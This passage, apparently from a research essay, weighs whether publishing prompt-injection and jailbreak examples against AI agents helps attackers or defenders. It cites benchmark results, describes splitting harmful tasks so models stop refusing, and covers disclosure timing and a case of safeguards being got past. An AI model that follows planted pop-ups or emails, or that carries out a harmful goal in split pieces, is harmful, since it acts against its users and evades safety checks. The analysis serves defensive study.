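| GPT-5, browser only | 100% / 96.5% | 100% / 84.2% | 100% / 96.5% | 80.0% / 76.7% | 56.7% / 50.0% |

The browser-only agents used software without the extra defences that Anthropic builds into its computer-control system, so the table does not compare the models alone.

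On the email pages, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.67% of runs when the user had asked it to reply to messages, and in 16.67% when the user had asked for a summary. Cao and colleagues think a malicious instruction is more convincing when it resembles the task the user assigned. A screenshot of the inbox would look much the same in both cases, so a reader can't judge from the picture alone how dangerous the instruction is.

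The following year, *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* tested some of the same public pages, unchanged, on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with 25 runs per model. Pop-ups led to an attempted compromise in 1 of 30 runs, and malicious text in messages or emails did so in 5 of 20. In most of these attempts, the agent started towards the place where the attacker wanted the data. Neither model typed in any of the planted credentials. Google's real login pages stopped the agents from going further, and the author points out that an attacker with a fake login page might have got more.

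The 100% figures came from browser-only agents, so they are a poor baseline for the 1 in 30 result. Sonnet 3.5 with full computer control attempted only 1% to 18% of the pop-up attacks in the original study. Sonnet 3.7 attempted 19% to 59%, so there probably was some improvement, though the test software also differed. The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval reaches 17% for the pop-ups and runs from 9% to 49% for malicious text.

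The replication is a good argument for publishing working pages. It cost about $10 in model fees and would not have been possible with screenshots, because an agent can't navigate them. An attacker could copy the messages that still get a response from the same pages, but any lure with readable text carries a similar risk.

### Private data, real brands and disturbing content

Screenshots also pose a privacy risk unrelated to attacks on agents, because they capture whatever is on the screen, including names, messages and account details that nobody meant to collect. An and colleagues captured their screens on their own devices and replaced or redacted the personal information. Public posts also need care, because the people who wrote them have not agreed to appear in an attack dataset. Aichberger and colleagues, for example, used a random post from the social network Bluesky.

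Real brands raise a different problem. Hu and colleagues altered screens from Amazon, Walmart and five other companies. Someone who saw one of these images without the paper could think the company had displayed the planted text, or blame the merchant whose listing it showed. Faithful copies of commercial pages could also help ordinary phishers. Zhang and colleagues avoided part of this by having a model remove a site's content but keep its layout and style, then filling the pages with new text and images. That protects the people whose posts and photos were on the site, though the pages still look like the company's own.

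Disturbing content is rare in these papers, but one of the two test goals in *MIP against Agent* sends the agent to a pornographic website. The researchers chose it to show that a hijacked agent could get its user fired. A harmless address would have tested the same ability without exposing anyone who reruns the experiment to pornography.

As precautions, researchers usually invent the accounts and files, use web addresses that lead nowhere, and plant attacks only in stored images or private copies of a site. Nobody can register an address with the reserved ending ".test", so an agent that follows such a link will not reach a real site, but an attacker could replace the address with a real one in seconds.

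Teams apply these precautions unevenly. In *Hijacking JARVIS*, software on the test device changes what the agent sees without affecting the app's database or other users. Zhang and colleagues blocked all outgoing traffic during their browser demonstration. According to its ethics statement, *VPI-Bench* tested agents only on imitation pages in sandboxed environments. However, its browser-only agents ran directly on a local machine with a real Google Drive account that the team had created, and the pop-ups sent agents back to the actual websites afterwards. Liu, Sun and colleagues used synthetic files and their own pages, but some of those pages were on GitHub's public hosting service, where a stranger's agent could in principle have encountered the altered picture.

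As a further precaution, researchers can publish a degraded copy of an altered image. Zhang and colleagues added slight random noise to their pictures on one social media site, and the attack success rate fell from 60.75% to 11.84% on one model and from 26.42% to 1.09% on another. Noise of that strength visibly spoils a photograph but is acceptable in a paper's figure. Researchers who want to repeat the measurement would still need the original file.

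## Single-step prompts and multi-step attack trajectories

A published screenshot shows one moment of an agent's work, and benchmarks usually score only the agent's next action. An attacker trying to steal the user's savings needs the agent to take several more steps. This is the basis for the claim that a single step is not a full attack.

### Turns and steps

A turn is one message from a user and the model's answer to it. In a single-turn attack, the attacker sends one prompt and the scorer reads one answer. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker spreads the request over several messages. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write the answer at turn t as

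rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

Here M is the model, qₜ is the latest message, and Hₜ₋₁ is the record of all earlier messages and answers. Each message may look harmless on its own, because the harm can come from how the message builds on the record.

A step is one call to an agent's model and the action that follows. In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) define a single-step test called a threat snapshot. The tester stops an agent at one moment, takes the full text the model would receive, and inserts the attack at a place an attacker could reach. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how close the model's next output comes to what the attacker wanted. In one example, the attacker has altered a file of coding rules, and the attack succeeds if the assistant adds a malicious package to the program it is writing.

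A multi-step attack needs several actions, each of which changes what the model receives next. It can happen without a multi-turn conversation, since one planted sentence can lead a model to click twenty times. A ten-turn conversation with a chatbot that has no tools is not a multi-step attack, because the chatbot takes no actions.

Bazinska and colleagues argue that any multi-step threat breaks down into a chain of snapshots, because the model keeps no memory between calls and receives the full context each time. But the researchers prepare the state each snapshot starts from, so testing four snapshots measures the success rate in each one and not how often an agent would get from one to the next. The team released a benchmark made entirely of single-step tests, so the whole release is low-risk if single steps are. It covers ten agent situations at three levels of defence, with attacks from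 a pool of 194,331 that people wrote in an online game.

### What the rest of the trajectory shows

Suppose a user asks an agent to switch to a cheaper home insurer. If the agent cancels the old policy first and then finds the new insurer's website down, it leaves the house uninsured. Each step is fine on its own, so the mistake can't be found by checking steps one at a time. Chen and colleagues have a category for such mistakes in ordering, and agents handled only 28.67% of those cases safely on average across their 13 models. The researchers judge the whole record of a run as well as its outcome, because a run can end well despite a dangerous step.

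The record also shows whether an agent recovers from failure. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task agents can finish, looked at transcripts of failed runs. Newer models adapted to mistakes much better than an older version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat the failed action. Recovery can hurt an attacker if the agent notices that it has strayed and returns to the user's task, or help if the agent gets past an obstacle to the attacker's task.

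Ding and colleagues count a visit to a phishing page as safe unless the agent goes on to submit personal information, so scoring a run requires its record through the final action. A test that stopped at the visit could have scored a safe run as a successful attack.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose an attack needs four steps and each succeeds 60% of the time. If the steps are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds of the next, the chance that all four succeed is the product:

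0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.13, an attacker who tries once will probably fail. The probability of at least one success rises to about 0.5 with five attempts and to 1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 0.75 with ten.

The product is also very sensitive to the success rate of each step. At 90% per step, the same four-step chain succeeds 66% of the time, about five times as often as at 60%.

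Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this model to ordinary work by proposing that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work then has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Under this model, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

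Real steps are not independent, though. The chance of completing the attack always equals the chance that the first step succeeds, times the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on. If we know only that each of four steps succeeds 60% of the time, the whole attack could succeed anywhere from 0% to 60% of the time. It reaches 60% when the same runs succeed at every step, as would happen if an agent that believed a false notice at the start kept acting on it.

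Repeated attempts at a task are not independent either. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. An agent that fails a task once will therefore often fail it again.

The attacker's odds depend heavily on whether repeated attempts succeed independently. If the 13% average comes from 13% of agents that always fall for the attack and 87% that never do, ten tries on one agent have a 13% chance of succeeding at least once, rather than the 75% expected from independent tries. But an attacker who leaves a lure on a public page, where ten unrelated agents read it, still has a 75% chance of catching at least one. If all ten run the same model, they may all respond the same way, and the chance falls back towards 13%.

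It is unclear whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao reports that Ord gave up the constant failure rate in 2026 and concluded that the risk of failure falls during a task. Zhao shows that the curves Ord relied on can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant rate, produces the same pattern. Zhao found evidence against a falling rate by comparing repeated runs of five leading models in one version of METR's data. In another version, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Both results rest on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and the tasks were ordinary, with no attacker.

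### WASP, which scores the start and the end

Measuring an attack chain directly avoids having to assume that its steps are independent. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) did this for web agents by giving each agent two scores. The researchers, at Meta, hosted their own copies of GitLab, a code-sharing site, and of a forum like Reddit. They gave agents small chores, such as commenting on a post, and planted instructions only where an ordinary user of the site could write. The 21 attacker goals ranged from posting a rude comment to deleting a project. With two chores per site and two styles of planted text, there were 84 tests.

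For the intermediate score, a language model reads the agent's reasoning and actions and decides whether the planted text diverted the agent from the user's task. For the end-to-end score, a program checks the final state of the site, for example whether stolen data reached the attacker's server. The table gives both scores for some of the agents, tested without extra warnings in their instructions.

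| Agent | Diverted from the user's task | Reached the attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o, text and screenshots | 42.9% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained to rank user instructions above web content | 53.6% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI o1, first setup | 85.7% | 16.7% |
| OpenAI o1, second setup | 58.3% | 15.5% |

The two o1 setups differ only in the type of message used to give the agent its standing instructions. Across all the team's experiments, the planted text diverted agents in 16.7% to 85.7% of tests, and agents completed the attacker's goal in 0% to 16.7%.

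Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 and the second o1 setup have the same intermediate score, 49 of 84 tests, but Claude completed the attacker's goal in 5 tests and o1 did so in 13. A single-step benchmark would have rated the two agents as equally vulnerable.

To find out where attacks failed, the team labelled the actions of one GPT-4o agent by hand. In nearly half the cases, its first action after reading the planted text served the attacker. It then occasionally went back to the user's task, but it often clicked on something irrelevant, even while its written reasoning showed that it was trying to do what the attacker wanted. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". Even with no attack, Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 succeeded on only 2% of a standard set of ordinary tasks for the two sites, and o1 on 21%.

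The low end-to-end rates may also reflect weak attacks. *ceLLMate* (2025), on confining browser agents, criticises WASP for relying on fixed attacks that seldom succeed and so barely test a defence. In *Prismata* (2026), on protecting web agents, WASP's plain attack succeeded only once against an unprotected agent, while the paper's main set of attacks succeeded 85.5% of the time on average. However, WASP's main results assume the attacker knows which task the user assigned, which favours the attacker.

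### A click that nobody made

Many benchmarks have only the first of WASP's two scores. *MMA-SafetyBench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,083 cases from websites, desktops, phones, documents and video. Each case uses the record of a harmless task, with a forged element, such as a fake system warning, added to what the model saw at one chosen moment. The paper calls the cases trajectories, but each score depends on a single output.

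For websites, desktops and phones, an attack counts as successful if the model names a point on the screen inside the malicious button. The software never makes the click, and Wang and colleagues state that they did not verify any change to the system or any resulting harm. By this measure, attacks on desktop tasks succeeded 42.58% of the time against Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 75.12% against GPT-5.

This score can overstate the danger. The real system might ask for a password after the click, or the agent might correct its mistake on the next screen. The test instructions also made the attack easier by telling the desktop agents to handle system dialogs without waiting for a person. Neutral instructions lowered the average attack success rate across all models and settings from 55.20% to 50.60%, and a strong safety instruction lowered it to 19.54%.

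The score can also understate the danger. In one desktop case, the model wrote that it would click the forged button to authorise access, then gave coordinates just outside it, so the attack counted as a failure. A real agent might have clicked again. Wang and colleagues therefore report a second rate that includes cases where the model accepted the attacker's instruction or abandoned its task without hitting the target. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet on desktop tasks, that rate is 78.95%, 36 percentage points higher than the rate for clicks alone.

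### Why single steps seem low-risk

These results give some support to the idea that publishing a single-step example does little harm. In WASP, most of the agents that began following the attacker's instructions never finished the attacker's task. Benchmarks like MMA-SafetyBench don't show that the first wrong action would have led to a completed attack. A reader who copies such an example therefore gets the easiest part of the attack and still has to work out the rest.

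WASP supports this better than any other evidence here, because it measures both the start and the end of the same runs. The browser tests in CUA-HandCrafted don't allow this comparison, because their single-step and multi-step rates come mostly from different models. There are several objections, and some of the replies are stronger than others.

### Harms that need only one step

A single model output can complete an attack, as when a chatbot writes a convincing scam letter for a user or an agent reveals a password that is already in the text it is working from. Bazinska and colleagues sort attackers' aims into six groups: stealing data, inserting content, manipulating decisions, making the service unusable, taking over systems or tools, and obtaining forbidden content. Their single-step tests cover a broad range of these aims, and for some of them the output itself is the harm.

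A defender of publication can reply that the attacker often still has steps to complete after the model has finished. Someone must still send the scam letter, and a malicious package does nothing until someone runs the program that contains it. Other goals sound like a single action but require several. Evtimov and colleagues describe a successful run in which a GPT-4o agent that was supposed to upvote a forum post instead changed the account's email address to the attacker's in five steps.

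This reply works well for the email address and fairly well for the scam letter, depending on how hard the remaining work is. It fails for the password, because the harm is complete once the attacker has the secret. But some one-step successes are harmless. Evtimov and colleagues criticise earlier tests that counted an attack as successful when the agent merely printed a silly phrase. So the number of steps matters less than whether the harm is complete when the example ends.

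### Harmless steps that add up

An attacker can also build a harmful result from steps that look innocent. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, asked models for working programs that contain a deliberate security flaw, using 100 programming questions with three possible flaws each. The strong models, from the Claude 3 family, nearly always refused. The weaker open-weight models usually complied but couldn't write programs that worked. The researchers then had a strong model write an ordinary program and a weak model add the flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither exceeded 3% alone.

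The strong model never produced anything malicious, so its safety training gave it no reason to refuse. For four of the five weak models, the combination worked best with the most capable strong model. Jones and colleagues expect this kind of misuse to grow as models improve. A model wrote the questions and GPT-4 judged the results, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real programs. But these limitations don't easily explain a rise from 3% to 43%.

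The experiment weakens the claim that harmless-looking steps are safe to release, but it gives little reason to withhold single-step attacks. The strong model received an ordinary programming request, which no benchmark would list as an adversarial example and nobody could keep secret. An attacker might learn from a publication how to divide the task, but a full trajectory or a program that generates attacks would show this better than a single example.

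How useful a ready-made split of a harmful goal is to an attacker also depends on the target model. Chen and colleagues tested cases in which a user splits a harmful goal into safe-looking requests to the same agent. Claude 4.5 Sonnet handled 98.53% of these cases safely, and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 1.47% safely.

### Conversations condensed into one prompt

*One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) condensed multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts. These prompts succeeded 70.6% to 95.9% of the time, depending on the model, and their success rate was as much as 17.5 percentage points higher than that of the original conversations.

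Although conversations usually give an attacker more opportunity, a single-turn prompt is not always the weaker form of an attack. *MultiBreak* (2026) compares single-turn prompts with conversations that have the same harmful aims, and finds that the conversations succeed more often and that success rises with the number of turns. But longer attacks often include more attempts. When Zhang and colleagues gave five multi-turn methods the same limits on turns, retries and total messages in MT-JailBench, some lost much of their advantage. The choice of judge also changed the results considerably.

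The number of turns is not a good guide to how dangerous a published prompt is. Condensing a conversation into fewer turns saves the attacker some typing, but it doesn't reduce the number of steps the agent has to take. An agent that has to open a page, fill in a form and submit it needs the same three steps however long the conversation was.

### Agents that do the remaining steps themselves

The argument for publication assumes that someone who copies a single-step example must work out the rest of the attack. With an agent, the attacker may only need to state the goal. The agent can already use menus and forms, and retry when something fails.

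WASP's own results support this. The o1 agents were better at choosing the right button, and they reached the attacker's goal more often once diverted. Evtimov and colleagues expect more capable agents to be less secure unless developers add protections. Suppose the first step still succeeds 60% of the time, but a more capable agent completes each of the other three steps 95% of the time. The chain then succeeds 51% of the time instead of 13%, with no change to the published example. In VPI-Bench, GPT-5, a newer model than any in the WASP tests, attempted every pop-up attack on the imitation Amazon pages and completed 96.5% of them. The gap between attempted and completed attacks, which made WASP's results reassuring, had almost disappeared there, though the sites and attacks were different.

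The best reply is that the company running the agent can block later steps even if the first one succeeds. *ceLLMate* tests this with a script that acts as an agent fully controlled by the attacker and tries to create a GitLab token that would give access to the user's project. The policies in the browser blocked all 12 attempts. *Prismata* reports that its defence cut average attack success from 85.5% to 0.7% and raised the share of tests in which agents under attack completed the user's task from 4.5% to 23.0%.

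Such defences protect only the people who install them, and an author who publishes an example usually can't know who has. The GitLab test also covers only one goal on one site. This objection therefore weakens the claim about single steps the most, because a low end-to-end rate measured today can rise when developers release a better agent.

### Ordinary instructions that end in harm

An agent may also be expected to stop when the harm becomes visible later in a task. Ding and colleagues tested this with OS-BLIND, their benchmark of 300 tasks with harmless instructions. In 159, the danger is in the agent's environment. In the other 141, the agent causes the harm while carrying out a task that looks normal, for example by forwarding a document that contains passwords.

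Attacks on Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded 73.0% of the time when it worked alone and 92.7% of the time in a system where one model plans the task and another operates the screen. Claude 4.5 Opus, a stronger model, had a lower attack success rate of 48.0% when working alone. Success rates fell substantially when the researchers rewrote the instructions to be openly malicious, so agents were worse at noticing harm that emerged during the task than harm stated in the request.

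The timing of refusals explains some of this. The two Claude models almost always refused at the first step or not at all, and refusals after the fifth step were extremely rare. The first step in the chain is therefore a real obstacle, but later steps add little chance that the agent will stop itself, so the chain does not amount to four independent chances to refuse.

MirrorGuard, a defence that checks the screen and the model's reasoning at each step, produced many refusals at the second and third steps. On 50 especially hard tasks, it lowered the attack success rate against one small open-weight agent from 100% to 24%. But with MirrorGuard, the same agent also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks.

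Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had refused when working alone but accepted when another model gave it the work in pieces. In a new test, attacks succeeded on 27.9% of these tasks with the original instruction and 79.1% with the list of pieces. When the team asked the model to reconstruct the user's original request from the pieces, attacks using the reconstructed request succeeded on 86.1%, so splitting the tasks had apparently removed the information that would have raised suspicion.

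The planning model also refused less often when it gave instructions in smaller pieces. In a test on 80 tasks, it refused 15 when it had to describe the whole job at once and 5 when it assigned two actions at a time. An instruction such as "Type the username" is normal by itself, even on a phishing page.

Reviewing a dataset item by item before publication can therefore miss the danger. A single screen from an OS-BLIND run may show only a half-completed form. The dataset still isn't especially useful to attackers, since phishing pages and scam emails are old techniques and some of the tasks have no attacker at all. This matters more for the claim itself, because an agent that has passed its first check may well carry out the rest of the harmful task on its own.

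### How many steps each kind of harm needs

How far a single-step example falls short of a complete attack depends on the harm and the type of agent. Deleting a project may take several clicks on a website, but an agent with direct access to tools may need only one command, and Chen and colleagues point out that such actions can be hard to reverse. The step counts below are estimates based on how the tasks work, except the count for the changed email address, which comes from a run that Evtimov and colleagues recorded.

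| Harm | Steps the model or agent must take | What a single-step example covers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer, such as a scam letter | One answer | All of the model's part |
| Leak of a secret already in the model's context | One answer or one opened link | The whole harm |
| Leak of a secret the agent must find first | Two or more | One part, usually the start |
| Harassing comment or downvote | One or two, if the agent is already on the page | Most or all of it |
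| Malicious package added to a program | One answer, before somebody runs the program | All of the model's part |
| Steered purchase | One choice, then several actions to pay | The choice |
| Program with a deliberate flaw, as in the test by Jones and colleagues | Two answers from two models | One of the two |
| Malware from an email attachment | Two or more, to download and run it | Usually the download |
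| Passwords entered on a phishing page | Several, ending when the agent submits the form | Usually the visit to the page |
| Account email address changed to the attacker's | Five in the recorded run | The first wrong click |
| Deleted project or files | Several clicks, or one command with direct tools | From the first click to the whole harm |

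## Whether fixes come faster than exploitation

A capable agent may be able to finish an attack from one copied step, so the harm from publishing that step can depend on how soon somebody blocks it. Authors who publish attacks often hope developers will use the examples before criminals do.

AI researchers borrowed this argument from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, trace it through the dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared mass-produced fake news. OpenAI called the plan an experiment in responsible disclosure, the security field's term for warning a program's maker about a flaw before telling the public. Critics of the plan also drew on computer security. A team at the University of Washington published Grover, a model built to write fake news, arguing that criminals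 could easily make their own and that defenders needed something to study. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile.

Shevlane and Dafoe think these arguments often work for software flaws, which can usually be fixed within weeks. They doubt the same holds across AI research, and they set out the factors that determine whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more.

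### What attackers gain

Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have discovered the same knowledge themselves or heard it from other attackers. Whether they would have is also the main question in estimating marginal misuse risk. For benchmark examples, the answer varies greatly by model, as FAR.AI's search costs showed.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuses that another team would soon publish the same thing and that the paper adds little to what is already in print. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. That is a good answer to authors who each call their own contribution small. It seems too strict for an attack pattern already in a public catalogue, because attackers have that pattern whether or not another paper includes it.

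Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Some publications contain everything needed to do harm, while others require money and further skills. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a group Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone". Ready-made code extends this zone to people with very little skill. A benchmark that includes exact payloads is therefore usable by many more potential attackers than one that only describes its attack categories.

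Defensive tools can also help attackers. Grover's team found that after they filtered out the fake articles their detector caught, the detector had more trouble with the rest. A benchmark that comes with a detector, as Yang's *AgentTrust* does, lets an attacker privately test versions of an example until one gets past the detector.

### What defenders gain

Defenders may also know about an attack before it is published. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that defenders are often large technology companies with many AI researchers, who are the people most likely to discover it independently. This is a problem for authors who argue both that their attacks are already well known and that publishing them will speed up fixes. If the patterns are too familiar to teach an attacker anything, most developers have presumably seen them too. The best answer is that the benchmark measures how often the attacks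 work. A developer may know about planted pop-ups without knowing that its own agent follows their instructions half the time.

Publication can also bring more people to work on a solution, and benchmarks do this well. *Prismata* could test its defended agent against WASP's attacks because Evtimov and colleagues had made the test public. But a developer can train a model on the published items until it passes, and the score then no longer measures general robustness.

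Publication helps defenders only if a good defence exists. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a weakness is superficial or built into the system, and whether defenders can detect the attack. Prompt injection is close to a built-in weakness, because agents have to read strangers' text to do their work. But a single known injection is fairly easy to recognise and block.

The fix must then reach the people who need it. A company that hosts a chatbot can update it once for everybody, but if thousands of firms run their own agents, each has to install the fix, and some never will.

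Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits. For example, criminals had recently imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no patch can stop people from trusting familiar voices. This concern applies less to benchmark examples than to the fake news and cloned voices of 2019, because benchmark examples attack a model that somebody can retrain or filter. The analysis also leaves out the scientific benefits of openness, including the comparable scores that are the basic reason for publishing a benchmark. These benefits can make a release worthwhile even if it slightly worsens security.

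### Rate of attack times time unfixed

A small model shows what the timing argument requires. Exposure is the number of attacks that reach a system before somebody fixes it, or the rate of attack multiplied by the time unfixed. Publication changes the rate, so the sum has two parts:

exposure = r₀ × t₀ + r₁ × t₁

r₀ and r₁ are the numbers of attacks per day before and after publication, and t₀ and t₁ are the numbers of days the weakness stays open in each period.

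Suppose a sentence planted on a web page makes a company's shopping agent reveal its user's home address. A few criminals have found the trick and use it twice a day. Once the trick is public, attackers will use it 50 times a day. These numbers are invented.

With immediate publication, the embarrassed company fixes the agent in 10 days, so the exposure is 50 attacks a day × 10 days = 500 attacks. With coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the company first and publishes once the fix is in place. The company takes 30 days because nobody is pressing it, so the exposure is 2 × 30 = 60 attacks. If the researcher keeps silent, the company discovers the trick by itself after 300 days, and the exposure is 2 × 300 = 600 attacks. The table also shows the results under two other assumptions.

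| Assumption | Immediate publication | Coordinated disclosure | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company can fix the agent | 500 | 60 | 600 |
| The company can fix it, and nobody else would have found the trick | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody can fix it, counted over 1,000 days | 50,000 | 48,560 | 2,000 |

In the top row, immediate publication is better than silence only because it makes the fix 30 times faster but attacks only 25 times more frequent. If attacks had become 40 times more frequent, silence would have been better. A 30-day embargo makes little difference when nobody can fix the weakness.

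Coordinated disclosure can also lead to more exposure than publishing at once. If the details leak on day 20 and the fix still arrives on day 30, the exposure is 2 × 20 + 50 × 10 = 540, which is slightly worse. If the company ignores the researcher for 90 days, the researcher then publishes, and the company fixes the agent 10 days later, the exposure is 2 × 90 + 50 × 10 = 680.

The model counts attacks whether or not they succeed, and it doesn't account for real attack rates rising and falling. It still shows that an author who argues that fixes will be fast also needs some idea of how much faster publication makes them and how many more people will attack in the meantime.

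### What software flaws show

Software researchers have measured the speed of both fixes and exploitation. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) used records from SecurityFocus and from CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. In the 2010 journal version, *An empirical analysis of software vendors' Patch release behavior*, disclosure makes a patch nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment. If that chance stays constant over time, the average wait falls to about 40% of what it would have been.

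Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute later analysed 473 flaws that attackers had exploited and concluded that releasing an exploit before a patch is available does not make companies treat the fix as more urgent (TMCnet, 2020). This may be compatible with the earlier result, since Arora and colleagues studied the disclosure of information about a flaw and Kenna studied exploits. If so, a benchmark author might create most of the useful pressure by announcing a weakness and withholding the adversarial examples.

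Disclosing a flaw can increase attacks far more than it speeds up the fix. Zero-day attacks exploit a flaw before the public knows about it. The Register (2012) reported that Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras of Symantec Research Labs identified 18 such attacks between 2008 and 2011 in data from customers' antivirus software. Eleven had previously gone undetected, and the attacks lasted 312 days on average. After public disclosure, the volume of attacks on a flaw grew by a factor of up to 100,000.

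At that extreme, fixing the flaw 2.5 times faster would hardly matter. But the 100,000 is a maximum, and it comes from flaws that attackers were already using. Silence is also risky, because during the 312 days attackers were exploiting flaws that nobody had announced. Together the results favour telling the vendor privately and publishing later.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A private report of this kind nearly failed in October 2026. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites whose language is known. In 2024, a developer working for the PHP Foundation noticed signs of a flaw in how it handles running out of memory. According to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026), other repairs came first because nobody had found a way to attack it, and the developers could not agree on a fix. On August 11, 2026, the security company Calif privately reported a demonstrated attack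 that used the same weakness to let an outsider run code on a server. The fix then became the top priority and shipped 71 days later, whereas the vague 2024 warning had not led to a fix in two years.

The secrecy failed just before the release. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* describes the sequence. On October 20, the reference numbers for this flaw and a related one began to circulate, and PHP moved its release forward by a day to October 21. That evening Calif mistakenly posted a video of its attack working. The next morning another company, Chainguard, published software containing the fix more than six hours early, and attackers can study a fix to learn what it repairs.

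Amazon had already recorded an attempt on October 17, as Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports. The head of Cloudflare, which shields websites from attack, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and later millions.

Repairs were much slower. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that nearly a week after disclosure, only about a quarter of the PHP services that reveal their version were running a fixed one, and 32.5 million were not. These counts somewhat overstate the problem because some suppliers repair old versions without changing the version number.

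Yet few attacks succeeded. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that, as of October 26, attackers had broken into one researcher's decoy servers, set up to be easy targets, but there was no mass exploitation. Attackers did get into 25 servers through Palo Alto Networks firewalls, some allegedly belonging to organisations affiliated with the US government, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026). About three weeks after the patch, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attempts and a handful of confirmed break-ins. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

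Fixes did not come faster than attacks here. Most known servers were still vulnerable when attempts reached the millions, but they were protected because the attack is hard to carry out. An attacker needs to know how a particular server's memory is arranged and can't easily find out without crashing the program. Chatbots rarely have this protection against jailbreaks. A prompt that works on a hosted chatbot usually works for anyone who pastes it in, although an altered image that must sit at an exact spot on a page is similarly fragile.

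Outsiders can't download a hosted chatbot's new filter and compare it with the old one, and the filter starts protecting every user at the same moment. WordPress, the website software, has neither advantage. When it shipped an emergency patch in July 2026, attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026).

### Fixing a model

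A developer can fix a jailbreak by retraining the model or by adding a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. In a 2024 study, Alwin Peng and colleagues tested how quickly the second method could work, an approach they called rapid response. They took one example of each of several jailbreak strategies, had a language model write many variations, and trained a classifier on the results. This cut the success rate of attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and that of attacks that differed from the examples by a factor of more than 15.

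This makes fixes easier, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave rely on methods of this sort when they argue that developers can act quickly. But it is a weaker argument for publishing, because if one example per strategy is enough, a researcher can send the developer a few examples, and the several hundred other items in a benchmark add little to the repair.

A fix must also work against reworded prompts. FAR.AI's testers found their universal jailbreaks mostly by rewording public techniques, so a low attack success rate on an old public prompt set may mean only that the developer has blocked those specific prompts.

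Some researchers think much of this work does little for defense. Javier Rando, who studies the security of AI models, complained in late 2024 that jailbreaking was turning into a contest for higher scores. Rando wanted researchers to look for new kinds of vulnerability, since everybody already knew that models could be jailbroken. In 2025, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, argued that research on breaking safeguards was, as a whole, not addressing the right problems. They asked for more realistic attackers and more attention to the whole product, where a company can also detect and ban abusers.

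Their criticism concerns research priorities, but it also applies to publication. An example that only confirms a known weakness gives developers little to act on but still gives attackers a tested prompt. The criticism applies less to a benchmark that uncovers a new kind of failure, as when Ding and colleagues found that agents rarely refuse after their first step.

### The Claude Fable 5 case

The best-documented jailbreak fix was in June 2026. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on June 9. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had unusually strict classifiers against cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work.

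Researchers at Amazon found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and wrote a report, which came to the US government's attention. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its employees, from Fable 5 and a second model. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers.

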